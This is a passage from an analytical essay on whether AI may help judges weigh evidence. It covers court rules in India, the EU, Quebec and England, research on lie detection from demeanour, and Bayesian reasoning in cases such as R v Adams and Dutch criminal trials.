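Clause (b) bars any judicial outcome, including a "finding of fact", from resting on algorithmic decision-making alone or "solely" on AI-generated material. If an Indian court heard the car dispute under these regulations, the judge could not rely on software alone to find that the seller made the promise. But the clause would not stop her from reading the software's report alongside the invoice and the testimony.

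Clause (c) calls for her to do something like this. AI may contribute to adjudication or sentencing with a "Human-in-the-Loop", which the draft defines as mandatory human review with a person holding final authority. The AI's output is only advisory, and the judge must evaluate the question independently. The clause therefore allows the fourth level of help but rules out the fifth, where no judge reconsiders the evidence.

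Clause (d) bans risk scoring for any purpose. Its examples are flight risk, reoffending, eligibility for bail and "determination of the credibility of parties or witnesses".

The clauses can work together if clause (d) is an exception to clause (c), so that a judge may take advice from AI but not in the form of a credibility score. This reading is harder to support because Regulation 3 defines risk scoring as giving a person a numerical or categorical score for the probability of some *future* behaviour, such as committing an offence or failing to appear in court. Read strictly, that definition does not cover a score for whether the buyer's friend is telling the truth about a conversation ten months ago. The drafters presumably meant to ban credibility scores, since they named credibility, and a court could give effect to that intention, but amending the definition would be simpler.

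Even on the wider reading, the ban covers scores but not written advice. Software could not rate the friend's credibility at three out of ten, but it could apparently write a paragraph explaining that the judge should be slow to believe him because he wants to help the buyer and has heard the story retold many times. The two outputs might influence her equally. There is still a case for treating them differently, because she can check the paragraph's reasons against the testimony, while a bare number comes without reasons and looks more precise than it is. The clause also does not mention reliability, so it does not obviously cover a score for how well an honest witness could have heard a conversation over a running engine.

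Other provisions would narrow the advice that clause (c) allows:

- Clause (e) bans any "unexplainable" system where the process may materially affect a person's rights. The draft expects an explainable system to give an understandable account of its reasoning and of how it weighted the factors. A language model can write such an account, but the account may not describe how the model actually produced its answer.
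- Regulation 16 bars the use of AI for "dispute-outcome prediction". Advice that the buyer has the stronger case comes close to that.
- Regulation 19 requires written approval for AI uses. Its list of permitted purposes includes document summarisation but not weighing evidence.

At sentencing, software could therefore suggest a sentence but could not score the offender's risk of reoffending, although some American courts accept such scores.

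Regulation 16 of the draft creates a presumption in favour of responsible AI adoption, and a court that refuses to allow a tool must record its reasons. The Indian state of Kerala has a stricter policy, quoted by the Victorian Law Reform Commission, which forbids using AI tools "to arrive at any findings" and makes no exception for advice.

The Supreme Court had not adopted the regulations in June 2026, when the committee extended the comment deadline to 15 July, and the wording may have changed since. Even after adoption, the regulations would bind trial judges in each High Court's territory only from a date that that court's Chief Justice announces, and different provisions could start on different dates.

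### The European Union's approach

The European Union's AI Act regulates the tool as well as the organisation using it. Its list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, includes AI systems intended to assist judicial authorities in "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and in applying the law to a set of facts (point 8(a)). A program designed to assess for a judge what the invoice proves about the car would be a clear example.

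The Act allows high-risk systems under certain conditions. The provider must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. A court that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it. The Act excludes some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks from the high-risk category, so a program that only sorted the car papers by date might be exempt from these duties. It is less clear how point 8(a) applies to a judge who puts the same papers into an ordinary chatbot, because the category depends on what a system is intended for.

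The Victorian Law Reform Commission quotes the Act's policy that AI may support judges, but final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". The Act would therefore allow an evidence tool that New South Wales judges should not use, provided its maker and the court met their duties. National procedural law could still forbid the tool.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses in Annex III. Courts and suppliers should check the date in the current consolidated version of the Act, which will include any later amendment.

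The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has more member states, has issued guidelines on generative AI in courts. They guarantee access to a human judge and provide that AI output is never binding. Like the EU's AI Act, they do not prohibit AI from advising judges.

### The reasons behind the rules

Some of the stated reasons concern faults in current systems. Bell warned judges in New South Wales about invented citations, biased or incomplete data and leaks of confidential information. His warnings covered legal research and other uses, and he gave no separate reason for keeping generative AI away from the evidence. The Victorian Law Reform Commission added the loss of judicial skills and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

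Other reasons would apply even to a system that made no mistakes. Quebec's courts objected that generative AI has no judgment or conscience, is not accountable to anyone and cannot understand the human context of a case. The commission reported that everyone it consulted supported a ban on AI for judicial decision-making, and that most thought the ethical concerns would remain even if the technology improved.

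Courts also want to keep the public's trust. In the Cour supérieure du Québec's press release *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), the four heads of Quebec's courts said they wanted to reassure the public. To keep that trust, a court can reasonably ban a use of AI without knowing whether it would lead to worse findings.

New South Wales, Victoria, Quebec and England all intend to review their rules, and the difference will matter when they do. Better software is a reason to relax the ban if the concern is invented facts, but not if judging is "exclusively human", as Quebec's courts put it.

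None of these rules is based on a published test showing that judges weighed evidence worse with AI advice. Courts have tested AI on less sensitive work. English pilots included summaries, chronologies and document analysis. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) gave 22 volunteer judges nine AI assistants for tasks such as revising text, translating and finding legislation. More than half of the 893 sessions used the writing assistant. Of the 19 judges who answered the final survey, 84 per cent thought AI compatible with their role, and none reported that it had influenced a decision. The court did not authorise the assistants to draft judgments or interpret the law, so the pilot does not show what would happen if judges asked them about a witness.

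### Whether judges follow the rules

Judges started using AI before there were rules for it. The Superior Court of Québec acknowledged that by 2024 several of its judges were using AI personally, without court oversight. In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec decision cited cases that did not exist, which raised the possibility that the judge had used generative AI. According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026), the episode added to the courts' sense of urgency about writing guidelines.

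A chatbot's advice about evidence is much harder to detect than an invented case, which anyone can look up. A judge might ask a chatbot whether the buyer's friend sounds believable, accept the answer and then write her own reasons, and nothing in the judgment would show it. English judges do not generally have to describe their preparatory work, so the parties would be unlikely to find out. India's draft would require any breach of regulation 20 to be reported to an AI secretariat, but someone would first have to notice the breach.

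## The arguments that weighing evidence needs a human, and the replies

The four main arguments for keeping the weighing of evidence human are that judges can read a witness's face and voice, that they understand what they hear, that a person has to answer for each finding, and that a mistake built into software would be hard to correct and would spread from court to court.

These arguments are partly about ability, meaning how accurately a judge or a program finds facts, and better evidence could overturn that part. They are also about legitimacy, meaning whether a court has the right to bind people by a finding made in a particular way, which a program would not settle even by scoring perfectly on every test of accuracy.

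Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, draws a similar distinction for law that AI writes or shapes. Avery calls accuracy, transparency and accountability "easy" problems because people can at least imagine solving them. The "hard" problem is whether that law should count as law in the full sense even if AI copied human legal reasoning perfectly. The same question arises for findings of fact. Even if a program judged disputed promises more accurately than any judge, the seller in the car case could still object that no person had decided whether he lied.

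### Reading a witness

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *2023 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary*, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that machines cannot fully replace the key people in a courtroom. He said much can depend on a shaking hand, a quivering voice, a bead of sweat or a break in eye contact. As an argument that a person must judge witnesses' credibility, this rests on three premises: demeanour shows whether a witness is telling the truth, people can read it, and software cannot.

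Roberts himself claimed less than this. His example was a judge assessing the sincerity of a defendant who speaks before being sentenced, not a witness describing past events. He said that most people trust humans more than machines to read such clues, not that humans read them accurately. He also mentioned a "human-AI fairness gap", the public's persistent view that human decisions are fairer. These are claims about public opinion, and they could be true even if judges read faces badly.

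Roberts said that legal decisions often involve grey areas, unlike line calls in tennis, where cameras have replaced many line judges because the ball either hit the line or did not. But whether the seller made the promise is more like a line call. The seller either made it or did not, and the question is hard to decide because there is no recording of what happened in the driveway.

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 published and unpublished reports, in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special equipment or training. They were right 54 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies. At those rates, if 100 honest people and 100 liars each made a statement, observers would believe 114 of them, 53 of whom would be lying.

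Seeing the speaker helped very little. People who watched video without sound did hardly better than chance, while people who read a transcript did about as well as those who heard the speaker, with or without a picture. This suggests that a reader loses little by not seeing the witness's face. Language models can also work from a transcript, but these results do not show that they read transcripts well.

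Demeanour can also count against honest people. When speakers had a strong reason to want to be believed, 47 per cent of viewers of silent video judged them truthful, compared with 54 per cent for speakers with less at stake. An honest seller who could lose £8,000 might look shifty only because the outcome matters to him.

Professional experience did not help either. In 19 studies that Bond and DePaulo found, experts, including police officers and judges, were no more accurate than ordinary people who assessed the same statements. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, reached the same conclusion from 108 studies. They also found no significant link between confidence and accuracy, so a judge who feels certain that a witness is lying is not much more likely to be right.

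The experiments measured how much people learn from a brief impression, which is only a small part of weighing evidence. In a typical experiment, the observer watched a stranger speak for less than a minute. A judge may listen to the buyer's friend for an hour while lawyers question him, and can compare his answers with the invoice and the text message. The 54 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often judges' findings are right.

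### What English judges now say about demeanour

Some senior English judges have reached similar conclusions. In the 2018 Court of Appeal case *SS (Sri Lanka)*, Lord Justice Leggatt wrote that it is "usually unreliable and often dangerous" to infer from demeanour whether a witness is truthful. A later ruling on the official UK Tribunal Decisions website quotes the passage when discussing a judge who had noted that a man "looked particularly awkward" while answering. A 2018 family court judgment, reproduced on the legal blog suesspiciousminds, records that the Judicial College trains judges to be "very circumspect" about demeanour.

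Before Leggatt (2022) gave his lecture *Would you believe it?* to about 200 people, the organisers asked them whether demeanour may offer important information about a witness's honesty, and 85 per cent said yes. According to Legal Futures' *Leggatt*, he told them that using demeanour as a guide to the truth was "like spinning a coin".

Leggatt's better-known judgment in *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013) is often cited in the same discussions, but it mainly concerns reliability, as the term is used here, rather than credibility, the subject of *SS (Sri Lanka)*. Leggatt warned that honest, confident witnesses can misremember, and said that judges in commercial cases should base their findings mostly on documents and known facts.

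Other judges have turned these warnings into an order for considering evidence. 2 Hare Court (2021), a barristers' chambers, describes a case in which a tribunal relied largely on a witness's demeanour to assess her account of events ten years earlier. Mr Justice Warby held that the tribunal had made an error of principle by asking whether it believed her before it considered unchallenged documents from the time. 33 Bedford Row's *The Importance of Contemporary Documents* reports that Lord Bingham, a former senior law lord, listed five ways to assess a witness. He put consistency with agreed or clearly proved facts first and demeanour last. A judge following this advice in the car case would start with the invoice and the text message, then ask how well each person's story fits them.

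Live testimony is still valuable. A collection of case summaries from Farrar's Building, another set of chambers, includes a judge's statement that oral evidence tested by cross-examination is the "gold standard", along with a warning that demeanour is not a reliable pointer to honesty. The two views are compatible because questioning produces new information. Once a lawyer asks the friend where he was standing, the judge learns that he was several metres from a running engine, which matters whatever his expression. A long pause might also prompt a useful follow-up question. The argument from perception therefore supports live hearings where somebody can ask questions, but it gives little support to the idea that judges can see who is lying.

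### Software that reads faces

If people are bad at reading demeanour, software might be better at it. Volokh's *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) suggests that a liar's behaviour may contain clues too subtle for most people to notice, and that computers might pick them up because they process more detail.

The experiments with human observers do not rule this out, since people could be missing clues that are there. But researchers have also looked for the clues directly. They examined 158 possible signs of lying and found that most had no connection with it and that the rest were generally only weakly connected. A camera can measure a weak sign more precisely than a person can, but that does not make the sign's connection with lying any stronger.

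Even if emotion-recognition software correctly detects that the seller is afraid, he may be afraid of being caught lying or of being disbelieved. To learn the difference, the software would need recordings of witnesses whom its developers knew to be lying or telling the truth. Courts seldom know which witnesses lied, and volunteers who lie in a laboratory have much less to lose than a real party.

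The research therefore counts against AI emotion recognition almost as much as against judges' impressions. Judges who distrust their own reactions to a quivering voice should not accept a program's score for it unless someone has shown that the score works on real witnesses.

### Understanding what a witness means

Some legal scholars argue that a judge weighs testimony using what she has learned about how people behave from living among them. A language model learns from patterns in text and has never bought a car, told a lie or been afraid of losing a case. On this view, it can produce something that reads like an assessment of testimony without understanding the testimony. These scholars regard this as a difference in kind, so they do not expect further progress in AI to remove it.

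They make a related argument about questioning witnesses. A fixed list of questions would not be enough, because a judge who questions the friend has to follow his answer, notice what it leaves open and choose the next question, perhaps while calming him down.

Volokh replies that people should judge a system by its output and ignore how the system produced it. Patients would want to use a program that diagnosed illness reliably, whether or not anyone called it intelligent. For legal questions, he would ask a panel of experienced evaluators, such as retired judges, which opinions persuade them, without telling them which ones a computer wrote.

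Volokh would test findings of fact by their accuracy rather than their persuasiveness. He proposes giving a program and several experienced judges the same set of cases, with recordings of live testimony, documents and summaries of forensic evidence. Some witnesses would be lying, some truthful and some mistaken. The organisers would know what had happened, perhaps because conclusive evidence emerged later, and would hide that evidence from the program and the judges. If the program found the truth at least as often as the judges, Volokh would consider it useful as an adviser and possibly as more. It would only have to match the average judge, because the best judges cannot hear every case.

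This test helps to separate two claims within the argument from understanding. The first, that a language model has not lived a human life, is hard to deny. The second, that finding facts accurately requires having lived one, is a prediction that the test could prove wrong. Someone who would still object after a program had passed is making a claim about legitimacy rather than ability, because they believe that understanding matters even when it makes no difference to accuracy.

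Volokh accepts that the test's cases, which have known answers, are not typical of all disputes, but asks why anyone should trust the program less than the judges in other cases. One possible reason is that a program could do well on the test by using features that only cases with known answers share. If most of the lies in the test cases came to light through recordings, for example, they might be bolder than the lies nobody discovers. The contestants would also watch recordings, so the test would not show whether a program can question a witness. Testing that would require live interviews, perhaps with actors who had watched a staged event.

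The second gap matters less if a program only advises. The program could suggest asking the friend about the engine, and the judge or a lawyer could decide whether and how to ask.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI judge would be undesirable in principle, even if it could predict how a good judge would decide a case. It would make those predictions from correlations, for example with patterns of syntax in legal texts. In the car case, a program might find against the seller because people who write "no dramas" have tended to lose in earlier judgments. The finding might be correct, but the reason for it would have nothing to do with what he said on the driveway. A judge receiving advice could reject that reason if she knew about it, so the objection is stronger against a program that decides cases than against one that advises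 and shows what it relied on.

### What legal training leaves out

Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, raise a more practical problem. Evidence usually concerns everyday facts, such as whether a person was in a certain place at a certain time, and training a language model on legal texts does not teach it those facts. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model searches a database before answering, helps little because a database of statutes and judgments would not contain them either.

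Judges have the same difficulty. A judge cannot learn from a law degree what the seller said, so she relies on the evidence and on her general knowledge of how people behave. Language models learn from far more than legal texts and can also use such knowledge, whether or not one calls that understanding. Linna and Linna therefore give good reason to expect little from legal training alone, but they do not show that a model cannot weigh evidence.

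The warning about the burden of proof is harder to answer. A judge must decide even when the evidence is unclear. If the testimony for and against the promise is evenly balanced, the buyer loses. A program that always produces the most plausible story might report that the promise was made, or that it was not, when the correct finding is that the buyer has not proved it. Linna and Linna say that an AI system that decided on weak evidence without correctly applying the rules on the burden of proof would bypass a fundamental part of procedural justice.

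This claim is about ability, so developers can test it. They could remove the friend's statement and the invoice from the file and check whether the program reports that the remaining evidence is insufficient. Linna and Linna recommend using AI in simple cases first and extending it to complex ones after researchers have developed better methods.

### Giving reasons

The seller may lose £8,000 and his good name if the court finds that he lied. Many lawyers believe that a court which does this to someone owes him reasons he can challenge and a person who answers for the decision. Because software holds no office and has no conscience or reputation to lose, they conclude that a person must make the finding.

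The need for reasons does not by itself show that a human must weigh the evidence. Linna and Linna say that every step in a legal decision must be justifiable and open to checking by the parties, the appeal courts and the public. Volokh expects AI judges to write opinions, since a bare result would not be credible. A language model can write reasons, but they may not describe how it reached its answer. The same may also be true of the explanations that India's draft rules expect.

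The reasons judges give are incomplete too. Maritza Dominguez Braswell is a magistrate judge in Colorado, one of the judges who handle much of the preliminary work in US federal trial courts. In *Invisible Judgments* (2026), she explains that a ruling rests on dozens of "micro-judgments", such as which document to read first and which facts deserve most attention. She could give an overview of how she reached a ruling but could not reconstruct every one of these choices.

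Written reasons are still useful because readers can compare them with the evidence. If a judgment says the friend was too far away to hear the promise, the buyer can point to testimony that the friend had walked over to join them, whether a judge or a program wrote the judgment. A written reason that misstates how the decision was made is a more serious problem when it hides an improper reason, such as the friend's accent. That can happen with judges as well as with programs.

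### Answering for a finding

Responsibility is harder to transfer to software. Courts rarely punish a judge for an honest mistake about the facts, so being responsible for a finding mostly means that an identifiable person has considered the evidence, puts her name to the conclusion and has to defend it in public.

This argument rules out the fifth level of help, where a program decides alone, but it allows advice. Judges already take advice from law clerks and expert witnesses and remain responsible for what they decide. But if a judge copies a program's paragraph about the friend without going back to his testimony, she has signed a finding made by no one who can be held responsible. The argument therefore allows the fourth level only if the judge weighs the evidence again herself.

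Volokh proposes that a court could eventually let an AI adviser decide cases itself, if it passes the tests and judges hardly ever need to correct it. He compares this to how law firms check each of an associate's drafts until they trust the associate's judgment, and then make the associate a partner. He thinks an AI judge might also avoid some human prejudices, such as favouring attractive people or lawyers the judge knows.

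This proposal exposes a difficulty for those who support human review, because the better the advice becomes, the less a judge seems to add by checking it. They can reply that a new partner becomes answerable for the work, while nobody does when a program is promoted. An official could answer for the system as a whole, as a hospital manager answers for a scanner. A lower error rate would not settle whether that is enough when a court finds that a particular man lied, because that is a question about legitimacy.

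Voters and legislators can still choose whether to have AI judges. Volokh believes that the US Constitution assumes human judges, and that appointing AI judges would and should require special constitutional authorisation backed by more than a bare majority. An amendment would make the appointments lawful, but someone who believes that only people may judge people could still object, as people do to other lawful practices.

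Public opinion does not settle the matter either, because people sometimes accept unfair procedures and reject fair ones. Researchers can measure whether people consider human decisions fairer, and the gap that Roberts described might shrink as people get used to AI. A court can use surveys to estimate whether losing parties are likely to accept its findings, which matters in practice, but not to determine whether they should.

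### Mistakes that repeat

The argument from safety is that a flawed program could do more lasting damage than one judge's poor reasoning. Findings of fact are hard to correct on appeal, and courts that all used the same program would share its flaws, whereas judges make mistakes for many different reasons.

Suppose 100 judges each hear a case like the car dispute, and each has a one in five chance of being wrong about the promise, for unrelated reasons. About 20 findings will be wrong, some favouring buyers and others sellers. Now suppose all 100 judges follow a program that is also wrong in 20 cases, but always because it gives too little weight to testimony from a party's friends. Every mistake then harms someone who relied on a friend's testimony, and an appeal court that used the same program to check the findings would probably miss all 20.

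One reply is that human mistakes also follow patterns. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested 167 US federal magistrate judges on written problems. Dominguez Braswell reports that they found the judges were affected by anchoring, framing and other biases that could lead to errors. Framing means that people see the same choice differently when it is described as a gain instead of a loss. Anchoring means that a number someone has just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. In the anchoring problem, some judges first ruled on a meritless request to dismiss an injury claim for being worth less than $75,000. They then awarded much lower damages than judges who had not seen the request.

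If most judges lean the same way, their mistakes do not cancel out, and the first half of the invented example is too optimistic about judges. But the reply only partly succeeds. The magistrate judges were answering short hypothetical problems, and the anchoring problem was about how much money to award, not which witness to believe. Dominguez Braswell also mentions some evidence that judges can compensate for a bias if they know about it and want to correct it.

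The anchoring result is also a reason to be cautious about AI advice. If an irrelevant figure can change an award of damages, a program's estimate that the promise is "30 per cent likely" may well change a judge's view of the friend. Every judge who used the program on similar facts would receive a similar anchor.

One clear advantage of software is that people can examine it more thoroughly than they can examine a judge. Developers could run the car case a thousand times and change only whether the witness is the buyer's friend or a passing stranger. If the results showed that the program undervalued friends' testimony, they could correct it for every court at once. But somebody has to run that test, and the parties in a single case see only one finding. If that finding looks plausible, an appeal court will probably leave it alone.

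People could also exploit a shared flaw. Volokh treats hacking and unexpected glitches as the main practical dangers of AI judges. If a lawyer discovered that a program gave too much weight to witnesses who mention exact times, they could encourage every client to do so.

Dominguez Braswell thinks the tool's design makes a large difference. Current systems often combine a chronology, a choice of issues and an analysis into one polished answer, so the judge cannot easily see the choices behind it. Dominguez Braswell considers this far more dangerous than invented citations, and proposes software that asks the judge questions at certain points. It might ask her to state the issue in her own words, then show how closely her version follows one side's argument. It might record her first impression and show it to her again at the end, or point out a fact she has assumed without support. In the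 car case, it could ask what evidence shows that the seller ever read the invoice.

This would be the third level of help, since the judge would still decide how much each piece of evidence counts. A flaw in the program would probably do less harm than one in a program that recommends findings, though it could still direct every judge's attention to the same points and away from others. Dominguez Braswell warns that a badly designed question could strengthen a first impression instead of testing it, and that courts should not assume the idea works until someone has validated it.

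## What calculation can and cannot do with evidence

If weighing evidence followed exact steps, software could carry them out. Scholars have proposed several formal methods. Van Leeuwen and Verheij's *A Comparison of Two Hybrid Methods for Analyzing Evidential Reasoning* sorts them by their building blocks: probabilities, scenarios (rival stories of what happened) and arguments. Probabilistic methods come closest to pure calculation, and English and Dutch courts have had to decide whether to accept them.

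### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how a new piece of evidence should change an estimate. The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before anyone considers the evidence. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence: how much more probable it is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds, which take the evidence into account:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

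Suppose the judge in the car case starts by thinking it equally likely that the seller did or did not make the promise, which is odds of 1 to 1. She then estimates a probability of 0.8 that the friend would testify to hearing the promise if the seller made it, and 0.2 if the seller did not, since friends sometimes misremember or take sides. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. The odds that the seller made the promise become 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80 per cent. A ratio of 1 would have left the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 would have favoured the seller.

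When there are several pieces of evidence, the judge multiplies by each ratio in turn. This works only if the pieces are independent, meaning that the only link between them is whether the claim is true. Two strangers who both heard the promise are independent witnesses unless they have compared their memories.

The Netherlands Forensic Institute has reported its findings as likelihood ratios since about 2005. Mackor (2025), in *Bayesian Modelling of Criminal Cases as a Whole*, gives the example of a shoe print. The scientist reports that the findings are "much more likely" if the suspect's shoe made the print than if a similar shoe did, a phrase the institute defines as 100 to 10,000 times more likely. Many readers, including judges, take this to mean that the suspect's shoe very probably made the print. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. Mackor illustrates it by pointing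 out that a cow very probably has four legs, but an animal with four legs is probably not a cow. To reach a conclusion about the shoe, the court also needs the prior odds, which the institute leaves to the court.

### R v Adams

In the 1990s, an expert explained to the jury at Denis Adams's trial in England how to apply Bayes' rule to a whole case. Adams was accused of a rape committed by a stranger. According to The Open University's *Expert evidence and forensic science in the courtroom*, the only evidence against him was a DNA match, and a prosecution expert put the chance of such a match at 1 in 200 million. The victim had described a man aged 20 to 25. Adams was 37, and she guessed his age as 40 to 42. She did not pick him out of a line-up, and a girlfriend gave him an alibi.

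The defence feared that the DNA would overwhelm the rest of the evidence, so it called the statistician Peter Donnelly to explain how jurors could combine all of it. Times Higher Education's *Probable cause?* describes the dilemma of combining the DNA, which came with a number, with an alibi that had none. Donnelly suggested possible values for the missing probabilities. In *Appealing statistics* (2007), he wrote about explaining the theorem to a judge and jury.

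The calculation used these figures:

- The prior odds of guilt were 1 to 200,000, which roughly reflects how many men could have committed the crime.
- The attacker's DNA was certain to match, and an unrelated innocent man's would match with a probability of 1 in 200 million. The likelihood ratio was therefore 200 million.
- The victim would fail to identify Adams with a probability of 0.1 if he was guilty and 0.9 if he was innocent, a ratio of 1/9.
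- The girlfriend would support his alibi with a probability of 0.25 if he was guilty and 0.5 if he was innocent, a ratio of 1/2.

The DNA evidence turns odds of 200,000 to 1 against Adams's guilt into odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of it. Multiplying those odds by 1/9 and then by 1/2 gives about 55 to 1, or a 98 per cent probability of guilt.

The defence disputed the match probability and put it at 1 in 20 million. The table shows the effect of that figure and of an even weaker one, with everything else unchanged.

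| Chance that an innocent man matches | Odds of guilt after the DNA alone | Odds after all the evidence | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 million | 1,000 to 1 | 55 to 1 | 98% |
| 1 in 20 million | 100 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 1 in 2 million | 10 to 1 | 0.56 to 1 | 36% |

All three match probabilities sound overwhelming, but with the last one Adams is more likely to be innocent than guilty.

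Scientists can study how common a DNA profile is, but nobody can look up how often a rape victim fails to recognise her attacker in circumstances like these. A juror who thought this victim would almost certainly have recognised her attacker might replace 0.1 and 0.9 with 0.01 and 0.99. Even with the prosecution's DNA figure, the odds would then fall from 55 to 1 to about 5 to 1. Two jurors can do the same arithmetic correctly and disagree about whether they are sure, because they disagree about the victim's evidence. A calculator can do the multiplication, but choosing 0.1 or 0.01 means deciding how much that evidence counts, as judges and jurors do when they weigh it.

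The jury convicted Adams. In 1996 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the trial judge had not explained how jurors who preferred not to use the formula should weigh the DNA against the other evidence. A second jury also heard about Bayes' rule and convicted him again. The Court of Appeal upheld that conviction in a judgment reported in 1998 and ruled that experts should not encourage juries to put numbers on non-scientific evidence.

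The court gave several reasons for keeping the method from juries. The case summary *Regina v Adams* quotes its view that Bayes' rule would draw jurors into "inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory and complexity". The court considered weighing evidence to be the jury's own task, done by common sense and not by formula. It also thought that precise-looking figures might hide the judgement behind them. It saw no good way for 12 jurors with different views of the victim's evidence to agree on one number, since an average might represent nobody's opinion.

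Software would make the arithmetic much easier, and a judge sitting alone does not have to average estimates with anyone. The objection about hidden judgement remains, and becomes more serious if the software also chooses the numbers.

### Courts without juries

Dutch judges decide criminal cases without a jury, and they have also rejected calculations for whole cases. In 2015 the Court of Appeal in The Hague set aside a report that applied Bayes' rule to all the evidence against a group known as the Six of Breda. The court said experts disagreed about which findings to include and how to estimate their probabilities, and that the findings in such a complex case were not always independent. In 2016 a district court set aside another expert's calculation, which suggested that the defendant was probably innocent. The court said that the question of whether the prosecution had proved guilt "is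 and remains reserved for the judge".

The same courts accept likelihood ratios for single pieces of forensic evidence. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in 's-Hertogenbosch held that forensic institutes agree on this use and that the dispute concerns only the analysis of whole cases.

Mackor thinks the courts were right to reject the reports but gave a poor reason when they called the method unreliable. Her own objection is that an expert who selects the evidence, estimates its strength and combines it is doing the judge's job. No expert knows enough about fibres, phone records and eyewitnesses to supply every figure. The same objection applies to software that supplies the figures as advice to the judge, which is the fourth level of help.

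Mackor would let judges make the calculation themselves. They would first reach a provisional view in the usual way, then make a rough estimate and look into any large difference between the two. People in the Netherlands jokingly call a very simple version "Bayes on a beer mat". Marjan Sjerps, a forensic statistician, told Mackor that it could give judges an extra check on whether their decision was reasonable.

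If the judge chooses every number, the software only combines them. The result is still an assessment of what the evidence proves as a whole, which is part of weighing it, so this is a mild form of the fourth level. The judge can trace the result back to her own estimates and change them, which she could not do if a program gave her only an 80 per cent probability that the promise was made.

English judges may resist even that. In *Nulty v Milton Keynes* (2013), a civil case about the cause of a fire, the Court of Appeal said that a judge cannot properly speak of a 25 per cent chance that something has happened, because either it happened or it did not. Supporters of Bayes' rule reply that the percentage describes how sure the judge is.

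### Evidence that is not independent

The Dutch courts' worry about independence applies to the car case too. Suppose the judge gives the buyer's own account a likelihood ratio of 3. If she multiplies this by the friend's 4, even odds become 12 to 1, or a probability of 92 per cent. But the buyer has retold the story in front of the friend, so the friend may be remembering the retelling.

A Bayesian network can represent this in a diagram, where each box stands for a claim or a piece of evidence and each arrow shows that one directly affects the probability of another. Each box has a table of probabilities that depend on the boxes pointing to it. The judge would draw arrows from the promise to both accounts, and another from the buyer's account to the friend's. She would then have to estimate how likely the friend is to support the buyer, given that the buyer has told this story. If she chooses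 0.8 when the seller made the promise and 0.5 when he did not, the friend's account multiplies the odds by only 1.6. That raises them from 3 to 1 to 4.8 to 1, a probability of 83 per cent instead of 92.

Software can do this for dozens of boxes, where a person working by hand would soon lose track. As *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) explains, the result shows how a rational observer who agrees with the model should update her beliefs. The seller's lawyer might object that 0.5 is too low or that the judge has left out an arrow, and the software cannot settle either objection.

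Some evidence is also hard to fit into a network. In a robbery case, some evidence shows that the event was a robbery and other evidence shows who did it. *Events and identity in probabilistic models of legal evidence* argues that networks need a richer formal language to represent how these two kinds of inference reinforce each other.

### Using a network to double-check a verdict

Critics of whole-case calculations often ask where the numbers come from. One response is to draw a diagram of boxes and arrows without numbers. Hampson and van Leeuwen, in *Investigating the value of qualitative Bayesian networks of complete cases*, explored whether such a diagram could help check a court's reasoning after the verdict.

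Two researchers used a 2025 judgment in which a Dutch appeal court convicted a man of robbing a supermarket at gunpoint. The evidence included security video, eyewitnesses, the robber's way of walking, a gun and phone location data, and no single item was strong. An outside expert chose the case so that neither researcher would know it beforehand. Each separately drew a network from the judgment, answered a set of questions about it, added probabilities and answered more questions. They then compared their work.

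Neither found a definite error in the court's handling of probability, though one was unsure and thought that a diagram without numbers could not show such errors. Both found steps that the court had not justified. One questioned the match between the defendant's car and the car on the video. The other noticed that the court had assumed that the man in the shop and the man near the car were the same person.

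Adding numbers to the diagrams changed their structure. While filling in a table about the gun, one researcher realised that the diagram needed a separate box for whether the robber's gun was gold. The same researcher removed an arrow between two eyewitnesses after trying to put a number on it. Both researchers said that the numbers, not the extra time spent on the case, had prompted these changes. This weakens the argument for leaving numbers out, because a diagram without them may contain mistakes that its author would notice when filling in the tables.

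The work was also slow. Reading the judgment and drawing the diagram took one researcher a little over two hours and the other five and a half. After talking to legal professionals, the researchers concluded that five and a half hours might be too long for judges deliberating on a case.

This was a very small study. The researchers were the only participants, both had experience with Bayesian networks, and they assessed the value of their own diagrams. Nobody spent the same amount of time just rereading the judgment, which might have exposed the same gaps. They also worked only from evidence the court had mentioned, so they could not have found important evidence in the file that the court had ignored.

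Van Leeuwen and Hampson later built a joint 51-box network of the same case and examined its results in *Casing the Joint*, published in August 2026. The probability of guilt started at 0.01 per cent, a rough estimate based on the number of gun-owning men in the area. With all the evidence included, it rose to 99.8 per cent.

Much of the final rise in the probability of guilt came from a witness the researchers did not trust. She had first said only that she recognised the robber's accent. After learning who the defendant was, she said the robber was her former partner. Her identification had a likelihood ratio of 141, the highest in the network, and raised the probability of guilt from 78 to 99.8 per cent. The gun evidence had a ratio of 1 and therefore no effect, although the defendant's gun was gold and all the witnesses had described a silver one. The researchers had chosen each probability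 because it seemed reasonable, and did not expect either result.

The network gave more sensible results for other evidence. The make of the car raised the probability of guilt from 73 to 87 per cent. Two further pieces of evidence about the car, with likelihood ratios of 12 and 14 on their own, raised it only to 89 per cent, because all three concerned the same match. Treating those two as independent would have raised it to 99.9 per cent.

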